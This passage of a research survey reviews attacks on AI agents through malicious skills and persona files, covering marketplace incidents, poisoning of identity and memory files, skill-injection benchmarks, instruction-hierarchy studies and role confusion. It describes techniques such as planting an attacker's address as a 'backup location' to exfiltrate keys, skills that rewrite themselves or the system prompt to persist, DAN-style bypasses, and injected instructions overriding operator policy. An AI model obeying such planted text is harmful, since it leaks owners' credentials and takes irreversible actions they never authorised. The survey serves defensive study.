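The marketplace showed more than 1.7 million installs for this family of skills by 2 August. The counter didn't track unique users and added up installs across related skills, so the number of victims is unknown. Vercel, which owns the marketplace, and GitHub removed the material within 12 hours of Zenity's report.

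In a separate announcement, Zenity (2026) said that more than 30% of the dangerous skills it had found used agents to download and run malware. One contained instructions for the agent to change its system prompt so that the agent would reinstall the skill if somebody deleted it. The Next Web's *Malicious AI 'skills' turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* points out that Zenity sells agent security and was promoting a new scanning tool. The Paperclip report at least gives dates, file changes and fingerprints of the malicious files, which other researchers can check.

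By October 2026, VirusTotal had expanded its analysis to 35,878 skills. Like the Paperclip guide, VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) deals with the basic problem that a reviewer and an agent may not read the same text.

### Has an attacker used a persona?

None of the campaigns in these reports used a character or a real person's style to get an agent to do harm. A few individual skills come close.

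- Two skills by one author, which Snyk included among its 76 malicious cases, tried to get around the agent's safety mechanisms in the style of the DAN jailbreak. They also inserted hidden characters into everything the agent wrote, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found no malicious action beyond that.
- A skill called devinism presented itself as "the first AI religion". Its installer added reminders to SOUL.md and AGENTS.md, where they could remain after the user deleted the skill. VirusTotal treats it as a demonstration of a dangerous technique, and the skill's author called it benign.
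- The wake-up skill invited agents into a "collective consciousness", told them to recruit others and had them check back with a server every four hours. VirusTotal thought it was probably an art project or social experiment.
- Scout describes a "cute community" skill that told agents to edit their memory and identity files and to post regularly.

These skills used the agent's identity in two ways, neither of which quite matches the case of the ruthless founder. The religion and the community skill wrote to identity files, which keeps their text in the agent's context long after installation. The collective gave the agent a group to belong to and a reason to spread the skill.

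One likely reason for the absence is that thieves have simpler methods. A program that copies passwords works the same way whether the agent is playing a founder or a librarian, and the attacker only needs the agent to run it once. A persona would be more useful to someone who wanted to bias many small decisions, such as which supplier an agent recommends, and the harm would be harder to notice. Snyk did find a few skills that, like the saboteur in the shop example, appeared mainly destructive. They included instructions to disable security measures or delete system files.

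The surveys would probably also miss many harmful personas. Unit 42's method passes a skill if it does only what it declares, and a founder skill can openly declare that it makes bold cuts. Such a skill could do harm without downloading anything, accessing a password or hiding an instruction. The marketplace figures are therefore reasonable evidence that persona attacks are not a major form of credential theft, but they contain almost no information about careless persona skills.

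Counting those would require running them. Zenity's tool already runs each skill in a sealed environment with a live agent and fake credentials, and records what the agent does. A similar test for personas could use a fake version of the shop's cloud account.

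## How much can a hostile author gain by altering an agent's identity or skills?

A hostile author can gain a lot. On a live OpenClaw agent, planting text in the identity files more than doubled the rate of harmful actions for all four models tested. For three of the four models, malicious scripts hidden in skills almost always worked. But the identity files contain much more than a persona, and no study has measured what a persona adds to a plain malicious instruction.

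### Poisoning a live agent

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, ran OpenClaw on a Mac Mini with access to Gmail, the computer's files and the payment service Stripe (in test mode). They wrote twelve scenarios in which the agent could do serious harm. In six, it leaks private data, such as a passport scan or the owner's access keys. In the other six, it does something hard to undo, such as refunding every recent customer or deleting its own workspace.

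Most of the attacks took two sessions. In the first, a message got the agent to add misleading text to one of its own files, or the user installed a poisoned skill. In the second, an innocent-sounding request triggered the harm. In one case, the team planted an attacker's web address in the agent's notes about its owner and labelled it the owner's backup location. When later asked to sync its settings to the backup location, the agent uploaded the access keys to that address.

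The team poisoned the agent's memory, identity files or skills, one at a time. Each model was tested on the twelve scenarios without poisoning and on 76 poisoned cases, five times each. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action without checking first. Asking for confirmation or missing information counted as a successful defence.

| Model | No poisoning | Identity files | Memory | Skills |
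|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 33.1% | 44.2% | 55.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0% | 63.1% | 80.8% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 75.4% | 83.3% | 71.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 85.4% | 89.2% | 88.5% |

Some of this increase probably occurs because the attacks supply information the agent lacked. An unpoisoned agent has no backup address, so it would have to ask for one, and asking counts as a defence. Once the address is in the file, the agent appears to be doing what its owner wants. Wang, Tu and colleagues write that it still recognises the upload as sensitive but considers the destination authorised. If so, the attacker has deceived the agent about a fact and may not have changed its priorities. A founder persona would instead have to change what the agent thinks is worth doing.

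### Accepting the text and acting on it

An attack through the identity files works only if the agent first writes the attacker's text into its files and later acts on it. To measure the second step separately, the team also ran the identity cases with the text already in place.

| Model | Agent accepted the edit | Agent did the harm once the text was in place |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.2% | 93.1% |
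| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.4% | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 76.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.4% | 60.8% |

The second column is more relevant to persona files, because a user who copies a stranger's SOUL.md has already completed the first step for the attacker. For Opus 4.6, this nearly doubles the risk, from 33.1% to 60.8%. Much of its apparent resistance came from declining to edit its own files. Models were most reluctant to change AGENTS.md, which holds the operating rules.

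With skills, installation completes the first step, and the result depends on whether the attacker uses text or code.

| Model | Instruction written in SKILL.md | Harmful code in a script |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.0% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.0% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0% | 77.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.3% | 100.0% |

Most of the models ran the scripts without reading them. GPT-5.4 did somewhat better because it occasionally read a script and refused to run it. An attacker who can include a script therefore has little need for a persona.

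A persona skill is text, so the SKILL.md column is closer to the founder case. Opus 4.6 followed the planted instruction in only 2 of 60 runs, which is encouraging, but Wang, Tu and colleagues attribute this to stronger models resisting instructions that don't fit a skill's documentation. An order to delete things without asking would be out of place in a skill for looking up internet addresses, but not in one about a ruthless founder.

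### How many identity attacks changed the persona?

The paper doesn't report this number. Its appendix lists 26 identity cases across four files but doesn't give a count for each file. SOUL.md and IDENTITY.md describe the agent, USER.md describes the owner, and AGENTS.md contains operating rules. The identity condition therefore mixes persona, facts about the owner, and plain instructions.

*Your Agent, Their Asset* describes only one identity attack in detail, a backup address in USER.md that had nothing to do with the agent's character. Its project page also describes identity attacks as planted addresses and contacts. But the appendix mentions "value modifications", so at least some cases probably changed what the agent was supposed to care about.

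Sonnet 4.5 resisted 14.6% of the identity attacks, equivalent to about four of the 26 cases, so if more than four cases altered the persona, some of those must have worked. We can't infer the same for Opus 4.6. Attacks on it succeeded 33.1% of the time, equivalent to about nine cases, and all nine could have planted addresses rather than altered the persona. It would therefore be a mistake to cite either figure as the effect of a hostile persona.

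### Defences for the same agent

The team tried three defences on Sonnet 4.5, the model with the highest attack rates. The first added warnings to the agent's memory, for example that refunds are irreversible. The second added safety principles to AGENTS.md. The third was a skill with a checklist for the agent to go through before any consequential action: whether the action traces back to a specific instruction from the owner, whether the agent could undo it, how many items it affects, and whether a word like "routine" is making it sound minor.

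| Defence | No poisoning | Identity files | Memory | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 85.4% | 89.2% | 88.5% |
| Warnings in memory | 8.3% | 36.2% | 35.8% | 76.9% |
| Safety principles | 13.3% | 49.2% | 55.0% | 75.4% |
| Checklist | 1.7% | 9.2% | 17.5% | 63.8% |

The agent's safety principles included a rule to confirm before acting on external systems, which is close to the shop owner's rule about deletions. Identity poisoning still succeeded about half the time, which is some evidence that planted text can override a standing rule. But this rule was softer than the shop owner's because it told the agent to ask "when in doubt", and an agent that believes it has the owner's own backup address may have no doubt.

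The checklist worked much better against planted text, probably because it made the agent examine each action at the moment of acting. It did little against scripts, since the harmful code runs without the model checking it. The checklist also had to be loaded at the start of every session. When the team only installed it, the agent didn't open it on its own, so identity attacks still succeeded 76.2% of the time. The paper doesn't report how often the checklist interfered with legitimate work.

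The team also tested *file protection*, an instruction in AGENTS.md to show the owner any lasting change to the memory or identity files and wait for approval before writing it. Across the four models, this cut the success rate of malicious edits from 87.0% to 5.0%, but it also cut the success rate of legitimate edits, such as recording a refund policy, from 100% to about 6%. Wang, Tu and colleagues conclude that an agent can't both learn freely and be safe from poisoning while learning and safety depend on the same files.

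That conclusion seems too pessimistic. The instruction required the agent to propose each change and wait for approval, and the test apparently counted an edit as blocked if the agent did so. In normal use, the owner could approve a legitimate edit with one word. However, the owner would face a stream of approval requests, and the protection would last only as long as they kept reading them. The instruction also can't protect owners who install a hostile persona file themselves.

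### Instructions that look at home in a skill

*Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections* (Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko, 2025) shows how easily an attacker can hide a harmful instruction among a skill's ordinary ones. The researchers added a backup step to a published skill for editing presentations, and Claude Code sent the finished file to an outside server. They had approved the agent's earlier commands with the option "don't ask again", which also covered the upload. A user who chose that option for a harmless resizing command might not realise what else it allowed.

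In *SKILL-INJECT*, Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) turned this into a benchmark with 23 skills and 202 pairs, each combining a planted instruction with an ordinary user task. In 76 pairs the instruction is *obvious*, meaning no agent should ever follow it, such as one to encrypt the user's documents and delete the originals. In the other 126 it is *contextual*. The backup step, for example, could be sensible company policy or theft, depending on who owns the server.

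The researchers tested each model in its developer's own coding agent. The table shows how often the models followed the obvious instructions. In the last column, the attacker tried five positions in the skill file, and an attack counted as successful if any one of them worked. That column uses a smaller set of instructions, so its results aren't strictly comparable with the others.

| Model | Single attempt | At least one of five positions |
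|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 72.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 38.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 19.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.3% |

The instruction's position in the file affected the result far more than the wording of the user's task. Model size was a poor predictor of safety, since Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three Claude models, was the safest.

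Without guidance on what the company allowed, the models followed contextual instructions more often, from 41.0% for Haiku 4.5 to 79.0% for Gemini 3 Flash. Haiku was about five times as likely to follow a contextual instruction as an obvious one. Not all of these cases are clearly failures, because a backup to a company server is often what the user wants.

To remove the ambiguity, the researchers added a system-prompt policy that either permitted the action or warned against it. They also tested a stronger attacker who could add a sentence to the skill's description, which the agent sees from the start of the session. These figures are averages for three of the models.

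| Policy | Instruction in the skill's body only | Instruction in the body and description |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 64.5% |
| Warning | 26.1% | 43.7% |
| Permission | 43.1% | 50.1% |

In the warning condition, the models followed a third party's skill over the operator's policy in about a quarter of cases. Under the definitions used here, this is an override, and it happened without a persona. Adding one sentence to the description brought the rate most of the way back to its level without a warning. The paper reports somewhat smaller figures for this effect in its text than in its table, so the exact size is uncertain.

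However, some of the warnings were easier to misread than the shop owner's rule, "Don't delete anything without asking". The sample warning forbids transfers to unapproved destinations without specifying which are approved, and the planted instruction calls the attacker's machine "our central server", so an agent could read both and believe it was complying.

The models also acted slightly less often, on average, when the policy gave permission than when there was no policy. Language models that screened the skills before installation had a similar problem. They passed 88% to 99% of clean skills and caught most of the poisoned ones, but many still rejected a skill after a policy had explicitly approved the action. They seemed to react mainly to how suspicious an instruction looked, and little to whether anyone had authorised it.

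### A wider range of harms

In *SKILLHARM*, Ning, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used coding agents to generate 879 attack test cases across 71 skills. In 687 cases, the skill contains harmful content from the start. In the other 192, the first use looks harmless, but a script quietly rewrites part of the skill, and the harm comes when the agent uses it again for a later task. The Paperclip attackers also waited before adding anything harmful, but they had to publish an update to do it, whereas these skills change themselves.

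| Model | Harmful from the start | Same, if the agent used the poisoned file | Explicit refusals | Harmful on later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.3% | 90.7% | 2.8% | 69.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 85.6% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.8% | 81.7% | 0.6% | 45.8% |
| Qwen-3.6 27B | 53.9% | 68.4% | 5.8% | 51.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 62.6% | 25.3% | 51.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.0% | 62.9% | 3.2% | 42.4% |
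| Kimi K2.6 | 48.8% | 62.0% | 20.0% | 32.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27.4% | 41.3% | 37.8% | 9.4% |

Many attacks failed only because the agent never used the poisoned file. In the delayed attacks on Opus 4.7, success rose from 9.4% to 41.5% when the agent used the file. Agents that get better at finding and using skills could therefore become easier to attack. This also applies to persona skills, which Kassis's agent often left unopened.

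GPT-5.4 looks much more vulnerable here than in the OpenClaw tests, where instructions in SKILL.md worked 35% of the time. The two studies used different agents and tasks, but how the attacks were built probably also mattered. Ning and colleagues told their generator to fit each attack into the skill's normal workflow and to revise it if a detector flagged it. Many of the attacks also used scripts.

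When an attack present from the start succeeded, the agent also completed the user's task correctly in 48% of runs, so users would often have had no reason to suspect anything. Opus 4.7 completed 61.4% of tasks with clean skills but only 47.6% with poisoned ones, partly because its caution sometimes led it to reject useful instructions along with harmful ones.

The better of two commercial scanners, in its strongest configuration, detected 55.6% of the skills that were harmful from the start. A warning in the system prompt helped some agents, but nearly all the agents still failed more than 70% of the time on a subset of especially effective attacks.

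The benchmark covers twelve kinds of harm, including data theft, sabotage of the computer and biased output, and attacks of every kind succeeded at least sometimes. In one kind, *goal hijacking*, a skill diverts the agent from the user's task to an unrelated objective. The ruthless founder persona would instead leave the agent cutting the cloud bill, as the owner asked, but change its views about what it could sacrifice. None of the twelve kinds covers this. It would also be hard to score with the benchmark's automatic checks, which test for a definite end state, such as a file in a certain place.

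### System cards and current models

The attack studies tested models from late 2025 and the first half of 2026. The newer results that developers publish in *system cards*, the safety reports that accompany their models, look far better. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-ranking instructions, and 97.13% of indirect attacks, in which malicious text arrives through a tool, for instance in an email. About one indirect attack in 35 therefore succeeded.

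TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* put the equivalent failure rate for GPT-5.6 Sol in August at 3.77%. TechRepublic notes that such percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use. Anthropic's June system card for Claude Fable 5 reported that the underlying model had achieved the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Both companies have since released newer models, so the current rates may differ.

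These numbers are hard to compare between companies. In June, VentureBeat found that four developers use different benchmarks and documents to report their tests. Anthropic's tests included 129 browser environments, for example, while OpenAI used an internal evaluation of connected services.

Results can also vary widely for a single model. VentureBeat, citing the Opus 4.6 system card, reported that 200 injection attempts in a restricted coding environment all failed. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 200 attempts produced at least one success in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. In the OpenClaw study, the same model followed 3.3% of instructions planted in a SKILL.md file, acted on 60.8% of attacks already in its identity files, and ran every malicious script.

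The low rates in system cards also come mainly from attacks hidden in material such as emails, where a model can ignore every command with very little loss. A 97% score on indirect injection may therefore be a poor guide to how GPT-6 Sol would treat a founder skill that its user chose to install. None of the three attack studies included a GPT-6 or Fable model, and these newer models could well be better at resisting attacks through skills too.

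### What would a persona add?

None of these experiments compares the same malicious instruction with and without a persona. A persona could plausibly help or hinder an attacker.

A persona could make a harmful instruction look as if it belongs. "Remove old backups without asking" would stand out in a skill for formatting spreadsheets, but not in the persona of a founder who hates waste. Opus 4.6 strongly resisted out-of-place text, and the models followed contextual instructions more readily than obvious ones, which suggests that fitting in could matter. However, the contextual instructions in Skill-Inject were also less harmful than the obvious ones, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fitting in.

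A persona might even make the explicit instruction unnecessary, which would leave a scanner with nothing to flag.

*Your Agent's Identity File Is a Security Surface*, a post by the persona-file marketplace ClawSouls, describes a milder case of an instruction that blends in. ClawSouls found a trading persona that told the agent to update CLAUDE.md, a separate file of standing instructions, with new strategy parameters. The persona wasn't malicious, and a trader would naturally keep a strategy up to date. But the same method could leave harmful instructions in place after the user removed the persona.

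Zhang and colleagues come closest to measuring the combination. In their jailbreak experiments, an evolved persona made a persuasion attack more effective. But the attacker in those experiments was the user, so the result may not carry over to an agent whose owner has forbidden the action.

A persona gives an attacker less control than explicit instructions do. Someone who wants a password sent to a particular address still has to write down the address, and the persona does not hide it. In the simulated surgery department, a chair given only character traits behaved less extremely than one given explicit rules. An elaborate persona can also arouse suspicion. In tests by Cartagena and Teixeira, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised one as an attempt at manipulation.

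An experiment could settle much of this by testing four versions of the same skill: plain, with the founder persona, with the malicious instruction, and with both. Each agent would also have the owner's rule to ask before deleting. If the persona and the instruction together caused more unauthorised deletions than we would expect from their separate effects, the persona would be making the instruction more effective. A fifth version, with the instruction and an unrelated character such as a librarian, would test whether any long description has the same effect.

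The experiment wouldn't have to be very large. If the instruction alone worked 26% of the time, as in Skill-Inject's warning condition, about 330 independent runs of each version would usually be enough to detect a rise to 36%. The researchers should test the same texts in both SOUL.md and SKILL.md, because otherwise they could mistake the effect of the file for the effect of the character.

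## Do models keep to the order of authority between operator, user and extension?

Current models usually follow the order of authority when two instructions openly conflict, but their reliability depends heavily on the model and on where the lower-ranking instruction comes from. In a July 2026 benchmark, models upheld the operator's rules against the user 84.6% of the time on average, but upheld the user's wishes against instructions in tool output only 69.6% of the time. Personas are harder to rank because they often influence behavior where nobody has given a conflicting instruction.

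### The 2024 proposal

An *instruction hierarchy* ranks sources of instructions to determine which one prevails in a conflict. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) proposed training models to put the system message, which the operator writes, first, the user's messages second, and text from tools, such as web pages, last.

Wallace and colleagues call a lower-ranking instruction *aligned* if it has the same constraints, rules or goals as the instructions above it. The model should follow aligned instructions. For example, if an operator sets up a car salesman bot and a user asks it to speak Spanish, it should speak Spanish. An instruction is *misaligned* if it opposes the higher ones ("You are now a gardening helper!") or is unrelated to them, such as a request to explain an equation from fluid dynamics. The model should ignore misaligned instructions if possible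 and otherwise refuse.

The team trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on both aligned and misaligned instructions. For aligned instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different levels of the hierarchy, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For misaligned instructions, they trained it to answer as if the lower-ranking text were not there. Training only on misaligned instructions could have taught the model to ignore all lower-ranking text, which would stop attacks but also make the model useless.

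The model resisted attacks up to 63% better than a version trained without these examples, and up to 34% better on types of attack left out of the training. It still followed most harmless instructions, though it did worse on two tests designed to provoke needless refusals. Describing the ranking in the system prompt, without the training, was much less effective.

As a simplification, Wallace and colleagues treated every instruction that appears during browsing or tool use as misaligned. That is sensible for web pages, but skills can also arrive as tool output, and a model that applied the 2024 rule strictly would ignore every skill its user had installed.

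### Early failures

In early tests, models often ignored the order of authority even in simple cases. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) put one formatting rule in the system prompt and a conflicting one in the user's message, such as writing at least ten sentences and writing fewer than five. They tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,200 combinations of task and conflict, each in a short and a longer version.

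When given a single rule, the models followed it 75% to 91% of the time. When two rules conflicted, they followed the system prompt's rule only 9.6% to 45.8% of the time on average. Telling the model that it must always follow the system rule helped somewhat, but the best result was 63.8%, for GPT-4o on the short prompts. The models rarely mentioned the conflict.

The models' own habits often determined which instruction they followed. All six models preferred lowercase to capitals and more sentences to fewer, regardless of which rule had priority. A similar effect could help the shop owner. If the agent already tends to ask before deleting things, the founder persona has to overcome that habit as well as the owner's instruction.

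### The operator, the user and the tool

In *IH-BENCHMARK*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) of the security company HiddenLayer tested 32 model configurations five times on each of 2,323 conflicts. In some, the user asked for something the operator had ruled out. In the rest, the user set an ordinary task, and a tool returned text designed to change the answer or trigger an extra action. Some of these tests used simulated agents for coding, shopping or health support.

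| Model | Operator's rule upheld against the user | User's wishes upheld against tool output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| GLM 5 | 86.3% | 71.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

Much of the progress since Geng's tests is real, at least for the leading models. But Grok 4.20 shows that a model can be good at obeying its operator and still follow instructions in a document.

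Text from tools changed the form of an answer more easily than it changed the agent's actions. On average, models resisted instructions to change the language or format of their answer 49.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for unauthorised actions and 80.3% for improper disclosures. If personas work the same way, a voice change should be much more common than an override. However, models may have resisted the actions partly because they looked dangerous, rather than because the text lacked authority. McCauley and colleagues used mostly harmless requests to limit this, but they can't rule it out.

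The wording of the operator's rules also mattered. Models upheld a ban on one particular tool 89.5% of the time, but a ban on all tools only 53.2% of the time. Detailed warnings about tool output raised average resistance from 63.4% to 76.2%, but the effect varied widely between models. Grok 4.20 rose from 31.0% to 88.9%, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, which started at almost the same level, reached only 35.2%.

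Models mostly achieved these scores while still doing the user's task, rather than by refusing to work. In the 10,000 cases the researchers checked where a model resisted text from a tool, the model fully completed the user's task in 79% and substantially completed it in another 17%.

Opus 4.6 had a perfect score on the benchmark, but in the OpenClaw experiments it carried out most of the attacks whose text was already in its identity files. The score therefore doesn't show that it is safe with extensions. The benchmark's texts came from sources such as product descriptions and support tickets, which have no authority to instruct an agent. An agent has much more reason to follow a file that describes who it is.

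### More than three levels

An agent may receive instructions from a company, a team, a user, several skills and other agents, all at once. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) sets out a five-level scheme and states that no earlier published recipe trains models on more than three or four levels.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, tested up to twelve tiers of authority. They labelled instructions with priority numbers and told the model which number takes precedence. In 427 coding tasks, the model had to write a working program and follow the highest-priority rule when style rules conflicted, for instance on indentation. Another 426 tasks added conflicting instructions to prompts from existing agents.

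The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4% and Opus 4.6 passed 33.2%. These rates understate how often the models followed individual instructions, because a model passed a task only if it satisfied every winning instruction. Coding tasks averaged six winning instructions, so a model that followed each one 90% of the time, independently, would pass only about 53% of the tasks even if all its programs worked.

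Accuracy fell as the number of levels rose, although the number of winning instructions stayed the same. Models scored 6.8 to 24.1 percentage points lower on the hardest version, with twelve levels, than on the easiest, with six levels and no conflicts. More reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score on the coding tasks from 15.5% to 60.9%. But changing the format of the priority labels lowered the scores of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 on those tasks by about eight points each, even though the order of the instructions was the same.

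Each conflict in this benchmark was inside a single message, so the benchmark measures whether models can apply a ranking written out for them. Ordinary agents have a harder job in one respect, because nobody gives the founder skill a numbered rank.

### Where reasoning models go wrong

A model that disobeys a higher-ranking instruction may have overlooked it, ranked it wrongly, or understood it and disobeyed anyway. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, used models' written reasoning to tell these failures apart. They tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6 35B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on conflicts between the system prompt and the user, with zero, four or eight harmless exchanges in between. When a model gave the wrong answer, a judge model looked for the first step that had failed:

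1. *Identification*: the reasoning leaves out or misstates a relevant instruction.
2. *Resolution*: the reasoning mentions the instructions but gives priority to the wrong one.
3. *Realisation*: the reasoning reaches the right decision, but the answer doesn't follow it.

Failures generally became more common as the conversation got longer, especially with formatting rules. Qwen at first ranked these rules wrongly, but in longer conversations it increasingly overlooked the system's rule. When the conflict was over secret information, Sonnet 4.6 mostly failed at the last step. In one such failure, a model noted that it must not reveal a secret code, then included the code in its answer.

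In a separate test, the system prompt required Gemma to respond only in English, and the user later asked for an answer in French. Gemma kept to English 61.7% of the time after one intervening exchange, but never after eight. But when the researchers asked it only whether the user's request conflicted with a higher instruction, it answered almost perfectly at every conversation length. The model could still recognise the conflict but didn't check for it while doing the task.

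For the shop, this suggests repeating the rule about deletions near the point where the agent might delete something. The owner also can't rely on the agent's written reasoning, because an agent could write "the owner wants me to ask first" and then issue the command anyway. Kariyappa and Suh treat written reasoning as useful evidence about a failure, but not as a complete record of what happened inside the model.

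### Training models to reason about priority

If models can recognise conflicts but often don't look for them, training them to look should help. Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, built a dataset of 7,192 examples for this training. Each had a system prompt with a rule that a program could check, such as a minimum number of highlighted sections. In half of them, another model had rewritten the user's request so that it conflicted with the rule. The team had the model reason about how the two instructions were related before it answered, and rewarded answers that followed the system prompt's rule.

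The table shows how often the models handled conflicts correctly on IHEval, an existing test of the hierarchy. The reminder is a short system instruction to consider how the two prompts relate and prioritize the system prompt.

| Model | Reasoning only | Reasoning with the reminder | After training, with the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 32.1% | 34.3% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.8% | 46.5% | 63.5% |
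| Qwen3-14B | 40.7% | 47.8% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 71.1% | 91.0% | 92.5% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 20.2% | 20.0% | 38.3% |

Training produced large gains for the smaller models without reducing their general abilities much, if at all. For the newest and largest model, nearly all the improvement came from the reminder. That model could probably already rank the instructions but needed a prompt to do so, much like Gemma in the test with French.

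Qwen3-8B scored 63.5% when Zheng and colleagues included conflicting instructions in its training data, and 54.0% when they trained it only on examples without conflicts. Leaving out the reasoning during training lowered its score more, to 45.3%, and also hurt its performance when the instructions agreed.

The training carried over to situations it hadn't covered. Qwen3-8B's score on conflicts that spanned several turns of conversation rose from 40.6% to 84.5%, although all the training examples had a single turn. When the system prompt contained safety rules, training also lowered the model's rate of harmful answers to one set of jailbreaks from 64.1% to 41.3%, even though the dataset contained nothing about safety.

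The main experiments used only two levels, system and user. A model trained this way has learned to follow the operator's rule over the user's, but its training did not include cases where the user installs a skill and then partly contradicts it.

### Role confusion

A model can rank instructions by authority only if it knows where each one came from. Markers in the context provide this information, but the model may not rely on them. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) that models identify a speaker largely by how the text sounds.

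They measured this with *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's activations. To train a probe, they put each passage of ordinary web text between the markers for five roles in turn: system, user, the model's private reasoning, its answer, and tool output. The probe was trained to predict the role from the activations. Because the text was the same for every role, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers.

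The researchers then applied the probes to normal conversations. In one conversation with a small open model, the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct markers, 83% without markers, and 85% when the researchers marked the whole conversation as the user's words. They found the same pattern in 200 conversations on each of four open models. Text written in the style of a user but marked as tool output scored 76% to 88% as user text and no more than 20% as tool output.

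Ye and colleagues call this *role confusion* and found that it predicts whether attacks succeed. In 1,000 attempts, a web page contained a command to send away a private file, and only the wording around the command changed. The agent obeyed 2% of the time when the probe's scores for the command as user text were lowest, and 70% of the time when they were highest.

This is a correlation, and the wording could also have influenced the agent in other ways. Another experiment gives better evidence that style is a cause. An attack that imitated a model's own reasoning succeeded 61% of the time, but only 10% of the time after the researchers rewrote the same argument in a neutral style.

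The probes require access to a model's activations, and Ye and colleagues used them only on models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. They argue that models that resist attacks mostly do so by recognising familiar ones. Opus 4.6's perfect score against tool output could be explained this way or by the model having learned to track roles properly, and a test of behaviour alone can't distinguish the two.

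*When Context Gets Root* (2026) gives the markers more weight. It argues that models are trained on so many examples of obeying text from privileged slots that anything the agent's software labels as privileged gains influence. The two accounts are compatible if models use both markers and style, and follow style when they conflict.

Role confusion could affect personas in two ways. First, Ye and colleagues found that text looked less like a system prompt to the model the further it was from the start of the context, and that adding system markers later made no difference. Hermes puts SOUL.md in the first slot, so a persona there is best placed to be treated as the operator's words. Second, personas often begin with "You are", as system prompts do, so a skill that opens this way might sound like the operator even though it arrives as file contents.

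Nobody has yet tested this with persona skills. Ye and colleagues raise the related open question of whether an enthusiastic product page could make the model more enthusiastic and more inclined to recommend a purchase. If so, a text could change the agent's character without containing any instruction.

### More refusals or better judgment?

An agent that refuses more bad instructions may have become better at recognising them, or it may simply refuse more of everything. Signal detection theory separates these with two numbers. Suppose we record how often the shop's agent stops to ask before it runs a command. H is the share of dangerous commands at which it stops, and F is the share of harmless commands at which it stops. Then

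d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The first number, d', is *discriminability*, which measures how well the agent tells dangerous commands from harmless ones. The second, c, is *response bias*. A lower c means that the agent stops more readily, whatever the command.

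Here are some invented figures for the shop:

| Agent | Stops at dangerous commands (H) | Stops at harmless commands (F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Told to be careful | 93% | 31% | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| With the founder persona | 69% | 7% | 2.0 | 0.5 |

The careful agent catches more of the dangerous commands, but it also interrupts the owner almost twice as often over harmless ones. It is no better at telling the two apart. The founder persona has the opposite effect. The agent still tells the commands apart as well as before, but it lets nearly a third of the dangerous ones through.

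Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, found that real system prompts mostly change how readily models refuse, rather than how well they tell safe requests from unsafe ones. They gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests under eight kinds of system prompt, each at three levels of detail. Response bias (c) averaged 0.30 under prompts that emphasised refusing and 0.55 under prompts that emphasised answering, and it was lower under the refusing prompts in all 13 models. More detailed prompts lowered c from 0.51 to 0.36. Discriminability (d') hardly changed with detail, going from 2.36 to 2.41, and depended mostly on the model.

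These were single requests to chat models, without personas or tools. The three frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, received only 28 to 30 requests each, so the result is much better established for the ten open models.

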